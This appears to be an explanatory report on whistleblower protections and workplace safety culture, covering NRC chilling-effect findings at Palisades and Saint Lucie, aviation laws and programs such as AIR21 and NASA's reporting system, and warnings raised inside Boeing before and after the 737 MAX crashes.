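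Routine inspections of how a plant finds and fixes problems include some interviews with workers about their willingness to report. When something suggests a deeper problem, the NRC can use Inspection Procedure 93100, a follow-up inspection devoted to the work environment, as it did at Quad Cities in August 2023. Late in 2024, a routine inspection there included interviews and focus groups with 179 people. The inspectors concluded that workers were comfortable raising concerns and that the company had dealt with the earlier findings, even though the number of allegations had more than tripled that year.

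The inspectors look for a chilling effect, which is the perception, after some event or decision, that the employer is discouraging reports. Once a whole shift crew or department shares that perception, the work environment counts as chilled. If the NRC concludes that a workplace is chilled and that the company needs to act, it typically sends the company a chilling effect letter, which is normally public. It can also write to a company after the Labor Department finds retaliation, to ask what the company is doing about the effect on other staff. It sent neither kind of letter in 2024.

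A chilling effect letter carries no fine. It usually leads to an independent assessment, in which the company pays outside specialists to interview and survey its workforce. A company has good reason to comply with the letter because it comes from its regulator, but the letter is only a request, and the NRC would need to take a further step to compel the company. At Millstone, by contrast, the NRC required outside oversight by order, which Northeast Utilities could not lawfully ignore.

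### Palisades, 2026

Palisades is a one-reactor plant on the shore of Lake Michigan at Covert. Its owner, Entergy, closed it in May 2022 and handed it to Holtec to dismantle. Holtec decided to restart it instead, and it is set to become the first American reactor to return to service after closing for decommissioning, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).

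By the summer of 2026, the NRC had learned of possible problems with the work environment through its routine inspections and what it called "other avenues". On 20 July it began a follow-up inspection under Procedure 93100. Three inspectors, including the manager of the agency's safety culture program, read documents, watched people work and interviewed staff. They finished on 3 September, a few days after Holtec had started loading fuel.

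On 13 October the NRC sent Fadi Diya, Holtec's chief nuclear officer, a letter accompanying its *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report 05000255/2026010* (2026). According to the letter, most people at Palisades felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns, but inspectors found a chilled work environment in two departments, supply chain and quality assurance. There were signs that employees there hesitated to use all the available ways of reporting for fear of retaliation. Managers had had chances to notice the problem from evidence in the plant's system for tracking problems, its concerns program and elsewhere, but the steps they had taken by the time of the inspection had not worked.

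The finding matters even though neither department operates the reactor. The supply chain department buys the parts, so its staff are well placed to notice a supplier's dubious certificate. Quality assurance staff check other people's work. The NRC's 1996 statement cited them as an example of people hired specifically to find deficiencies, and named their group as a place where other workers might take concerns they did not want to raise with their boss. If quality assurance staff are afraid to speak up, they fail at the main purpose of their job, and workers elsewhere in the plant lose one alternative to going to their boss.

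The inspectors found no violation of NRC requirements, but the NRC has no requirement that employees feel free to speak. To find a violation, the inspectors would have needed to identify a particular person whom Holtec had punished for a particular report. They did not need such a case to find the departments chilled. Inspectors do cite Palisades for violations when a rule applies. In August the NRC (2026) had reported two violations there, both of very low safety significance, from an inspection by its radiation specialists earlier in the year.

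The NRC (2026) announced the October letter to the public as a chilling effect letter. In it the agency made these requests of Holtec:

| Request | When |
|---|---|
| Tell the workforce about the letter | No date |
| Send the NRC a plan for evaluating the work environment | Within 30 days, so by 12 November |
| Meet the NRC to agree on what the plan means | About two weeks after the NRC receives it |
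| Have an independent organisation with nuclear experience carry out the evaluation | No date, but after the plan |
| Correct what it finds and measure whether the corrections work | No date |

The plan had to cover what Holtec would do in the meantime, how the evaluators would be independent of the departments concerned, and whether the problem had spread to other parts of the plant. It also had to explain how Holtec would address the effectiveness of its concerns program and its system for correcting problems. The evaluators had to speak to enough people, from enough parts of the workforce, to support "meaningful conclusions". The deadlines apply only to the planning, not to the evaluation or the repair.

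The NRC also did not delay the restart. It reasoned that independent checks on work, supervision, and cooperation between departments would catch mistakes even if some employees were hesitant to raise concerns. Inspectors had also found that people throughout the plant were committed to safe operation, willing to follow procedures, and aware of their duty to stop and ask when unsure. The agency was therefore confident that problems in two departments would not adversely affect the restart.

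That reasoning is convincing for mistakes that a second person can see, such as a valve left in the wrong position. It is weaker for a part with a forged test record, because the part looks like any other once installed, and the people most likely to catch the forgery work in the two chilled departments. The NRC itself had cautioned in 1997 that a good safety record alone should not reassure anyone about the work environment, because fear may show up in a plant's performance only later.

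Opponents of the restart went much further. The Nuclear Energy Information Service (NEIS), an Illinois group that campaigns against nuclear power, described the NRC as "seemingly co-opted" and the schedule as fast-tracked. NEIS's *"Nuclear Amateur Hour" Results in Trifecta of Problems* (2026) pointed out that Holtec had never run a nuclear plant, that nine of 15 candidates had failed the exam to become reactor operators, and that Holtec had botched the fuel loading. A fuel assembly had tilted after the crew released it in September, and Holtec had to build a machine to retrieve it. An allied group, Don't Waste Michigan, included a "Worker Big Chill" in its list of perils. Arnie Gundersen, a nuclear engineer who has served as an expert witness against the restart, complained in *An Open Letter to the US Congress on the Current Crisis* (2026) that the NRC had ignored or rebuffed his safety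 concerns for three years.

These critics already opposed the restart, and an expert witness who fails to persuade a regulator is in a different position from an employee who is afraid of the boss. Their point about the schedule deserves more attention. Every week of delay costs Holtec money, and the NRC has warned since 1996 that workers may expect supervisors to be less receptive to bad news when delays are expensive. At Millstone, the agency made employees' willingness to speak a condition of restarting. It had much more reason to do so there, because the problems extended across the plant and came with a long list of violations. Still, the NRC has unusual leverage over a plant waiting to restart, and at Palisades it chose not to use that leverage for this purpose.

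By 30 November Holtec had retrieved the tilted assembly, loaded all 204 assemblies and closed the reactor vessel. It still had to test the safety systems and bring the plant to operating temperature and pressure before starting the nuclear reaction.

### Saint Lucie, 2024

The most serious recent case before Palisades concerned the operators at Saint Lucie, a plant with two reactors on Florida's Atlantic coast. In 2024 the number of allegations from people on the site rose from four to 20, and ten of the concerns they raised were about a chilling effect. Most of the concerns came from the operations department.

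NRC inspectors looked at the plant that June and reached two very different conclusions. One group interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. It concluded that they felt free to raise concerns, though most were hesitant to use the employee concerns program. A specialist in safety culture led a separate evaluation of operations, with about 75 interviews. That team found that the behaviour of senior managers had created a chilled work environment, in which the majority of operators would not take a nuclear safety concern up their own chain of command. The first 12 interviews alone would have missed this problem, which is presumably why the NRC was so particular, two years later, about the number and range of people Holtec's evaluators should interview.

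Workers at Saint Lucie also made six retaliation complaints to the NRC in 2024, three of them involving operations. The agency closed all six without substantiating any, and in two of them the worker had decided not to pursue the matter. If the NRC had only been able to look for proven retaliation, it would have missed that most of the plant's operators did not trust their managers with a safety problem.

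The NRC did not send the Saint Lucie plant a chilling effect letter in 2024, although the department where workers were reluctant to raise concerns was the one that runs the reactors. Under its policy, the agency "typically" sends a letter when corrective action is warranted, which leaves the decision to its staff. Independent assessors examined the plant's safety culture in November 2024 and February 2025. NRC inspectors returned in December 2024 to check the company's response, and in March 2025 they interviewed 29 people, mostly from operations, and found no new problems.

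Allegations fell to three in 2025 and two in the first nine months of 2026. Operators may have started taking their concerns to their managers again, or they may have concluded that calling the NRC achieves little. The March interviews support the first explanation, but they covered fewer than half as many people as the evaluation that found the problem.

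## What protection does aviation give to people who report hazards?

Aviation workers can have two reasons to keep quiet about a hazard. Their employer may retaliate, as in a nuclear plant. The FAA may also punish them for a mistake the report reveals, because it licenses pilots, mechanics and flight dispatchers individually and can suspend their licences. AIR21 protects workers from retaliation by their employers. Confidential reporting programs, the oldest of which dates from 1976, offer some protection against the FAA.

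### Whom AIR21 covers

When Congress passed AIR21 in 2000, the law covered employees of an "air carrier" and its contractors and subcontractors (U.S. Code, *Protection of employees providing air safety information*, 2001). Someone who built aircraft had a claim only if the employer counted as an airline's contractor, which was open to argument. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid* (2026) describes one parts manufacturer that did count, because the FAA regulated it extensively and its airline customers relied on it to follow FAA rules. Boeing employees also tried to use the law, and the Department of Labor's case list includes two complaints against the company with 2016 docket numbers.

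Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and drew attention to the companies that design and build aircraft. Congress responded by passing a law on aircraft certification, which was enacted on 27 December 2020 as part of a larger spending package. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Section 118 of that law replaced the airline-only wording of the whistleblower protections.

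AIR21 now applies to any company that holds one of several FAA certificates. An air carrier certificate lets a company operate as an airline. A type certificate approves an aircraft's design, a production certificate lets a company build copies of it, and an airworthiness certificate lets an aircraft fly. The law also covers these companies' contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The landing-gear inspector's employer might once have argued that it worked for an aircraft manufacturer and not for an airline, but that argument would no longer help it.

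The law's coverage is still unclear in places. A contractor must perform "safety-sensitive functions", which the law does not define. OSHA's investigators start from the FAA's list of jobs that require drug and alcohol testing, such as flying, maintenance and air traffic control, but they also treat drug-testing laboratories and training centres as possible contractors. Nobody has defined "supplier". Coverage of work done abroad is even less clear. An American company's subsidiary dismissed a Chinese national in China after the employee raised concerns about a local subcontractor's parts. A Labor Department judge rejected the employee's claim, finding too little connection to the United States, although American airlines allegedly used the parts.

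### Reports and refusals

The law protects employees who report to a manager, an FAA inspector or a government hotline, as well as those who are about to report if the employer knows it. Routine paperwork can also be protected. Jones, a pilot for the charter company Exclusive Jets, emailed managers a list of safety complaints and wrote up defects in aircraft logbooks, which grounded some of the planes. The company dismissed him and argued that the logbook entries were not protected. According to the Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions*, the board found that logbook entries are not always protected, but that his were because he had already complained that other pilots were failing to record defects.

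After OSHA dismissed Jones's complaint, a judge awarded him $196,005 in back pay and $15,000 for distress, and the board upheld both sums in December 2024. The company argued that it would have fired him anyway because of a long history of performance and personality problems. But its own records contained no warnings, and it had promoted him to captain five months after his only negative evaluation.

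Unlike the nuclear statute, AIR21 has no clause that protects refusals, but the review board has interpreted it to protect employees who refuse an assignment they reasonably believe would break aviation safety rules. Pilots have the strongest position, because FAA regulations give the pilot in command authority over the aircraft and forbid that pilot to fly it if it is unsafe. In one of OSHA's examples, a pilot heard from a colleague that the aircraft had flown through severe turbulence earlier that day, and refused to take off until mechanics had made the mandatory inspection. In another, a pilot refused to fly after judging that the crew was too tired.

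One hazard can lead to complaints under two laws. OSHA describes an air ambulance base where water leaks had caused mould in the crew's quarters. A complaint that the mould was making people ill comes under the general workplace-safety statute, but a complaint that the crew might be too ill to fly safely comes under AIR21, which sets an easier test for the worker. A pilot who mentions only the illness may therefore have a weaker claim.

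### Time limits

An aviation worker has half as long to complain as a nuclear worker, but gets the job back sooner if OSHA finds retaliation.

| | AIR21 | Section 211 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for complaining | 90 days | 180 days |
| Time allowed for the investigation | 60 days | 30 days |
| Time allowed for the final order | 120 days after the hearing | 90 days after the complaint |
| Reinstatement when the employer objects to OSHA's findings | Takes effect anyway | Waits |
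| Move to federal court | No | After one year |

AIR21, the statute reproduced in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, sets no automatic consequence for a late decision by the Labor Department. A worker can ask a federal court to make the department perform a duty, but a federal court in Washington state held in 2018 that a Boeing employee could not bring the AIR21 claim itself there. A court of appeals can review the department's final order, so Whistleblower Network News' *Report Details FAA’s Overwhelmed System for Airline Safety Whistleblowers* overstates the limits in reporting that whistleblowers cannot appeal to a federal court at all.

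If a company ignores a final order, the worker or the Labor Department can sue to enforce it, and the FAA may impose a civil penalty. The law discourages baseless complaints only mildly, since an employer can recover at most $1,000 in legal fees for a frivolous one.

### One report, two agencies

Suppose the landing-gear inspector sends her evidence of false sign-offs to the FAA and, after her dismissal, complains to OSHA.

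The FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation receives a whistleblower's safety report. It runs the agency's hotlines and, according to the FAA's *Office of Audit and Evaluation* page, is independent and reports directly to the head of the FAA. Congress wrote the office into law in 2012, after FAA inspectors revealed that the agency had let Southwest Airlines fly aircraft overdue for inspection. The FAA's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2022* uses the office's statutory title, the Office of Whistleblower Protection and Aviation Safety Investigations.

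The FAA office assesses how likely it is that someone broke a safety rule. According to the FAA's *How to File an AIR21 Whistleblower Complaint*, the office keeps the whistleblower's name from the company, and inspectors do not disclose that they are looking into a whistleblower's report. The FAA does not accept anonymous AIR21 complaints, though its hotline takes anonymous safety reports. Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers, explains that the FAA can impose fines or suspend or revoke certificates if it finds violations.

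An aviation worker who files a retaliation complaint with OSHA cannot keep it secret. The Labor Department must tell the company her allegations and the evidence for them, so that the company can respond. It must also notify the FAA, and OSHA later sends the FAA its findings. According to the FAA's *AIR21 Whistleblower Protection Program* page, only OSHA decides whether retaliation occurred, so the FAA depends on OSHA's findings when it considers a fine for retaliation.

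OSHA and the FAA can reach conclusions that seem to conflict. AVweb's *Department Of Labor Orders Pilot Reinstated After Whistleblower Investigation* reports that OSHA ordered Metro Aviation to reinstate a pilot and pay more than $171,000 in back wages and $17,000 in other damages. Metro said it would challenge the order and that the FAA's investigation had found "no substantiated violation" of its rules. Even if Metro described the FAA's result correctly, the retaliation claim could still be valid, because AIR21 also protects reports that are reasonable but mistaken.

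A worker who wants the hazard fixed depends entirely on the FAA's part of the process, and Congress has questioned how well that part works. A Senate committee reported in December 2020 that investigations by the FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation were not necessarily independent or impartial. The FAA's administrator asked for a review of the office's practices the next month. Congress later provided for a peer review of the office when it renewed the FAA's legal authority, according to Whistleblower Network News.

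### Nicholas Air

In 2019 Colin DeBuse was training to become a captain at Nicholas Air, a private aviation company. He was riding as an observer when the captain, the only person on board qualified to fly that aircraft, left the cockpit in flight. The captain also did not wear an oxygen mask, although the rules required a qualified crew member to wear one at that altitude. DeBuse reported the incident to his supervisor and explained that he was capable of flying the plane but not qualified to.

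He then refused to train with the same captain. Nicholas Air scheduled the training anyway, and he repeated on a conference call that he considered it a safety issue. The company put him on unpaid leave, in a letter that gave his refusal as the only reason, and offered him simulator training with an outside company instead. He never returned a signed copy of the training agreement, and Nicholas Air fired him.

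The case passed back and forth inside the Labor Department before it reached a court.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 8 December 2021 | A judge finds for DeBuse |
| 13 May 2022 | The review board sets aside the award and asks the judge to decide whether the refusal to train was protected |
| 24 May 2023 | The judge finds that it was, and restores the award |
| 6 December 2024 | The board agrees |
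| 28 February 2025 | The board refuses to reconsider |
| 10 September 2026 | The Fifth Circuit rejects the company's appeal |

The refusal became the central issue because the company linked it to the suspension in its own letter. Nicholas Air argued that the refusal did not concern an imminent violation. The board answered that an employee need not wait for a violation before raising a concern, and that a pilot with DeBuse's experience could reasonably have expected more reckless flying from the same captain. Nicholas Air also argued that the refusal lost its protection once the company arranged other training in response to the complaint. The board rejected this because AIR21 protects the act of giving information, whatever the employer does about it afterwards. Under the company's argument, an employer could have ended a worker's protection by responding to the report, then punished the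 worker for making it.

DeBuse won about $2,700 in back pay for a 15-day suspension, plus interest and his legal costs (Ryan, 2026, *Nicholas Air Loses Appeal in Whistleblower Case*). He won nothing for losing his job because, although the judge found that his protected activity had contributed to the dismissal, the judge also found that Nicholas Air had proved it would have fired him anyway for not signing the training agreement. DeBuse did not appeal that part. The company also objected that the judge had unconstitutional protection against removal, but the Fifth Circuit found this no reason to overturn the decision.

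The two punishments had different outcomes because the company could not separate the suspension from the refusal, but had a later, independent reason for the dismissal. Without the award of legal costs, few lawyers would take a $2,700 claim through five Labor Department rulings and an appeal. AIR21's time limits did little to speed the case, since the final order came three years after the judge's first decision.

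Some aviation workers sue under state law instead. Briahna O'Neill, a former software manager at Wisk Aero, Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary, sued in a California court in 2026 for wrongful termination and discrimination. According to *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* (Popa, 2026), she alleges that Wisk cut back software testing required by the FAA to meet a 2025 flight deadline, and dismissed her weeks after her second internal report. No court had tested those allegations when the suit became public in July. State law may matter more to employees of companies like Wisk, because a company still developing its first aircraft may not yet hold the design and production certificates that most clearly bring a manufacturer under AIR21.

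### Reporting to NASA

AIR21 protects employees from retaliation by their employer, so it is of little use to a pilot who misheard an instruction and descended too early. The employer may never find out, and the pilot's main worry is penalties from the FAA. Yet a report could warn other crews who may be about to make the same mistake.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too soon and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

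The FAA set up a national reporting program in 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and the FAA still pays for most of it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew can all use it.

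The reporter's name and contact details go on a detachable strip of the form. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They stamp the strip with the date and send it back without keeping a copy, so the reporter has the only proof of filing. Before adding the report to a public database, the analysts remove names and other details that could identify the people involved. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

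An FAA regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the agency from using reports made to NASA under the Aviation Safety Reporting Program in enforcement action. The FAA also promises, in its advisory circular on the program, not to fine reporters or suspend their licences even if it proves a violation from other evidence, such as radar data. This second protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the person filed the report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it, and the person had no other violation on record in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

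The program does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The waiver also does not apply if the event shows that the person is not competent to hold the licence. It does not bind employers either, so an airline that learns of the mistake another way can still discipline the pilot.

NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976 and was receiving about 100,000 a year before the pandemic. Reporting is voluntary, and people who have broken a rule have an extra incentive to report, so the totals do not measure how often a hazard occurs. Two hundred reports of a confusing runway sign are good evidence that the sign is confusing, but not that it is more dangerous than a sign with only 20 reports.

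### The airlines' own programs

A problem at a particular airline is harder to solve when the reporter's identity has been removed. Since the 1990s, many airlines have run Aviation Safety Action Programs under written agreements with the FAA and usually a union. A committee with one member from each party reads every report and tries to agree on what to do, such as providing extra training or changing a checklist. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA does not seek a legal penalty and the company does not discipline the employee over the reported event. The committee rejects reports that involve deliberate disregard for safety, crime, alcohol, drugs or falsified records.

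These programs depend on agreements that any party can leave. The one covering American Airlines' pilots lapsed in 2008 after the company and the union disagreed over discipline, and it took months to restore. Such disputes are less likely to disrupt the NASA system because the airlines are not parties to it.

Neither channel suits the landing-gear inspector, because her colleagues' false sign-offs are deliberate and she has made no mistake herself. She needs a body that will investigate the sign-offs and a law that protects her job.

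### The European rule

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, covers both reporting and protection. Pilots, engineers, controllers and others must report listed events that pose a significant risk, normally within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to notify the national authority. People may report other hazards voluntarily. The authority keeps names out of its database.

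The regulation is built on a "just culture", in which front-line staff do not face punishment for honest mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but do for gross negligence or wilful violations. Subject to national criminal law, a member state may not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated breach that it knows about only because someone reported it. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report unless the person acted wilfully or showed serious disregard for an obvious risk.

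The American waiver is broader in one way, because a pilot who reports to NASA may avoid a suspension even when the FAA has other evidence of the violation. The European rule better protects someone who mainly fears their employer, since it forbids employers to punish people for what they report and requires each country to name a body to hear complaints. In the United States a worker would have to get that protection from an airline's program or from AIR21.

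### What the waiver is worth

The Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the FAA's 150-day suspension of a pilot's licence in a dispute that began when an owner tried to change a Cessna jet's tail number. A pilot earning $150,000 a year would lose about $62,000 if unpaid for that long. A report to NASA takes perhaps half an hour, so someone facing such a penalty has a strong reason to file one.

The FAA gives up little by waiving penalties for people who report their mistakes, because it would never have learned of many of those mistakes otherwise. But the offer works only because the FAA can impose penalties. An agency that could not suspend licences could still promise confidentiality, and some people would report out of concern for others, but it could not offer protection from a punishment they feared.

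Since 2015 the FAA has handled many honest mistakes with counselling or retraining instead of penalties, even when nobody filed a report. The waiver is therefore probably less valuable than it was in 1976, but pilots still have reason to file because they cannot know how the FAA will treat a particular mistake.

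## What happened to the warnings about Boeing's aircraft?

Boeing's best-known whistleblowers thought the company was designing or building aircraft badly, whereas confidential reporting suits people who have made an honest mistake themselves. Most of them told their managers before anyone else. Some did so before the 737 MAX crashes of Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019.

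Software called MCAS played a central part in both crashes. Boeing added it because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. That sensor gave false readings on both flights. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS forced the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. Most pilots had not known the system existed.

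### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to people at the manufacturers. It used to appoint these people individually. Each appointee worked under the supervision of a contact at the FAA, usually while drawing a salary from the company.

In the 2000s the FAA moved to a system called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which authorises an experienced company as a whole to choose and manage the people who act for the agency. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, known as authorized representatives. They decide whether designs and parts meet FAA rules, while Boeing pays them and appraises their work.

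The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, describes how thin the FAA's supervision of Boeing was. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or one engineer for every 60 or so representatives. The FAA at first let Boeing approve about 40 per cent of the certification plans for the MAX, then handed over more as the project went on, including safety documents about MCAS.

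The new system also put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to limit the number of questions the specialists received. A representative could still contact the FAA, but only to clarify a documented method of showing compliance. A representative who suspected that a design was legal but dangerous would naturally ask colleagues on the project, and if they had a plausible answer, the matter ended there. No rule required the representative to tell the FAA.

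### Doubts about the design

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

In 2013 Boeing staff discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function could have "a greater certification and training impact", so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. An authorized representative agreed with this. Boeing later told the committee that staff had only agreed to keep the name MCAS, but the minutes limit that name to internal use.

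In December 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a representative asked about MCAS activating repeatedly, which had given a test pilot trouble controlling an aircraft. Boeing reviewed the second question, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Neither question reached the FAA.

These questions look more decisive in hindsight than they were, since engineers on a project this size raise many doubts and most come to nothing. But a bad sensor and repeated activation did bring down the Lion Air flight, and the FAA never had the chance to judge Boeing's answers. Joe Jacobsen, an FAA engineer who had worked for Boeing, later estimated that six to eight of the agency's experienced engineers would have spotted the flaw if anyone had briefed them.

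Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer who worked on how flight crews respond to failures, was among those who wanted the MAX to have synthetic airspeed, a calculated estimate of speed that helps to expose a faulty sensor. Boeing's 787 already had it. In 2013 a company pilot warned that making it standard would probably jeopardise the goal of sparing airlines extra simulator training for their pilots. An internal Boeing document recommended it anyway in 2014, but managers turned it down. Ewbank left in protest in 2015. By his account, his manager had told him, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." The feature might have given the Lion Air crew another clue, although the Ethiopian crew diagnosed the fault correctly without it and still crashed.

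Ewbank also said that Boeing had kept information from a regulator. The European aviation agency knew of five incidents in which a 737's automatic throttle had disconnected and the crew had not responded properly, and in 2014 it asked whether Boeing knew of others. Ewbank and a colleague found five more that might have had the same cause. He discussed them with two levels of management, and the company decided not to tell the agency.

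Warnings that reached the FAA did not always lead to action either. Michael Collins, who worked at the FAA for 29 years, told Senate investigators that at least 13 FAA engineers, a pilot and four managers had questioned how the agency assessed the MAX's rudder controls, and that the agency went ahead regardless. He also said that managers had overruled an FAA specialist who wanted the 787's lithium-ion battery enclosed in steel and vented to the outside. The FAA grounded the 787 in 2013 after battery fires, and the fix it then required included a vented steel box.

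In November 2016, while the MAX was being certified, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives. Of the more than 520 who replied, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure, most of them more than once. About 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later stressed that 97 per cent understood how to report undue pressure. That is a weak reply, because people can know the procedure and still be afraid to use it.

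### Ed Pierson's request

Ed Pierson, who had served 30 years in the US Navy and its reserves, was a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle. In the spring of 2018 Boeing was raising production from 47 aircraft a month to 52. Parts arrived late, and employees worked weekend after weekend.

On Saturday 9 June Pierson emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program. He wrote that 38 unfinished aircraft stood outside the factory, that the workforce was exhausted, and that schedule pressure was leading people to bypass procedures. He said he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft, and he recommended stopping the line until the backlog was clear.

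Campbell answered early the next morning that quality came before schedule and that the company was trying to give people time off. It took Pierson more than five weeks and another email to get a meeting. At the meeting on 18 July, Pierson said the military would stop work if it saw similar signs of trouble. Campbell replied, as Pierson remembers it, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Pierson retired early in August. By the first week of September, the *Seattle Times* reported that the plant was about 31,000 tasks behind schedule.

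After the Lion Air crash Pierson tried again, this time from outside the company.

| Date | Whom Pierson told | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2018 | Muilenburg | A company lawyer called in January |
| 7 February 2019 | Boeing's general counsel and the lawyer who had called | Boeing did not stop the line |
| 19 February 2019 | Every member of Boeing's board | No reply |
| 10 March 2019 | | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed |
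| 12 March 2019 | The board again | No reply |
| After the second crash | The FAA, the accident investigators and the Secretary of Transportation, in seven letters | An FAA interview, after Congress pressed for one |

By March 2020 the FAA had interviewed Pierson for three hours and spoken to more than a dozen employees at Renton. He thought well of the interviewers but called the agency's response "dangerously slow". He said that as late as August 2020 the FAA had not contacted a witness at the top of the list he had given it.

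Muilenburg testified that Boeing had examined Pierson's concerns, added quality checks and reported back to him. Pierson denies that anyone reported back. When the committee's chairman asked Muilenburg whether Boeing had slowed production, he said it had not.

The House committee found no evidence that the specific production problems Pierson identified contributed to either crash. His warning still deserved an answer, because he was describing conditions in which mistakes were likely, and managers can check whether such a description is true before an accident happens.

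### After the crashes

On 29 April 2019, seven weeks after the second crash, Ewbank, who had by then returned to Boeing, filed an internal ethics complaint. He objected to Muilenburg's claim that there had been no "technical slip or gap" in the design of the MAX. He wrote that Boeing knew from its own analyses of past accidents that an aircraft must detect bad sensor data before acting on it. He added that fear of retaliation was high despite the company's assurances. Newspapers reported the complaint that October.

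Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the MAX program, told the House investigators that he had not heard of the synthetic airspeed proposal until then. He said Boeing sometimes rejected changes because of schedule or cost, or because nothing required them. Ewbank later suggested that outside experts should review complaints like his, because company lawyers have a reason to protect the company from liability.

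In September 2020, the House committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and that the FAA had delegated too much. The Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff wrote the *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (December 2021), which relies largely on the accounts of seven named people from Boeing, the FAA and the engine maker GE Aviation. Those accounts are more convincing where an agency checked them or internal documents support them.

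In 2009 Martin Bickeboeller, a senior Boeing engineer, complained inside the company that large sections of the 787 from outside suppliers did not match their specifications. He says Boeing then took him off the program and gave him poor appraisals. In 2014 he went to the FAA, which confirmed his allegations about supplier oversight and issued a corrective action plan. In October 2021 he asked the agency to take enforcement action, saying that Boeing was repeating the violations. By then Boeing had stopped delivering 787s because of production defects, some of them in parts from the same suppliers.

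Richard Kucera, a GE employee, inspected the company's engine for the Boeing 777X under authority delegated by the FAA, and found 20 to 30 discrepancies that GE had to resolve. In 2021 his supervisor threatened to fire him for endangering the schedule. GE then put him on a "coaching plan" that, as he read it, made him responsible for the condition of the engines he was supposed to inspect impartially.

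Surveys suggest that these were not isolated worries, though none gives a clean measure.

| Date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | More than 520 Boeing authorized representatives | 39% had perceived undue pressure |
| October 2019 to February 2020 | 1,814 of the FAA's 7,147 aviation safety staff | 49% thought nobody would address a safety concern; 34% named fear of retribution as a reason for not reporting |
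| May to July 2021 | Members of Boeing's ODA unit, of whom the FAA interviewed 32 | 35% raised concerns about undue influence |

Three-quarters of the FAA's staff did not answer the second survey, and people with grievances may have been more likely to reply. The third survey was small, but the FAA took it seriously enough to tell Boeing in August 2021 that the company's culture appeared to make it harder for members of the unit to communicate openly with the agency.

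HeraldNet's *Whistleblower report* credits the testimony of Ewbank, Pierson, Jacobsen and Collins with helping to push the December 2020 certification law through Congress. The law extended AIR21 to aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. It also restored part of the older system by requiring the FAA itself to approve each member of a company's certification unit and to assign its own safety advisers to them. Finally, it ordered a panel of experts to review Boeing's safety culture.

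According to FLYING's *Senate Committee's 737 Max Report Critical of FAA, Boeing*, Boeing responded to the Senate report by saying that it encouraged staff to speak up, offered confidential and anonymous channels for doing so, and protected them from retaliation. The Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS. A judge dismissed that case in November 2025, after Boeing agreed to pay or invest about $1.1 billion.

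### The door plug and the expert panel

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an extra emergency exit. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened the plug to repair rivets and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Nobody had recorded opening it, so no inspector knew to check. In June 2025 the board blamed Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and said that weak FAA enforcement had contributed.

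The expert panel published its findings seven weeks after the blowout but had begun work long before it. Koenig (2024) reported that the panel saw a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees, and that staff who checked aircraft questioned whether they could raise problems without retaliation. Isidore and Wallace (2024) wrote that the panel found no "objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety" that matched Boeing's descriptions of itself.

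Boeing had reorganised the ODA unit in 2021 and 2022 to keep managers from interfering, and the panel thought this had helped. But Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), a summary of the findings, reports that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Some employees told the panel that they had not received an expected raise after voicing a safety concern, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing repeated that it strictly prohibits retaliation.

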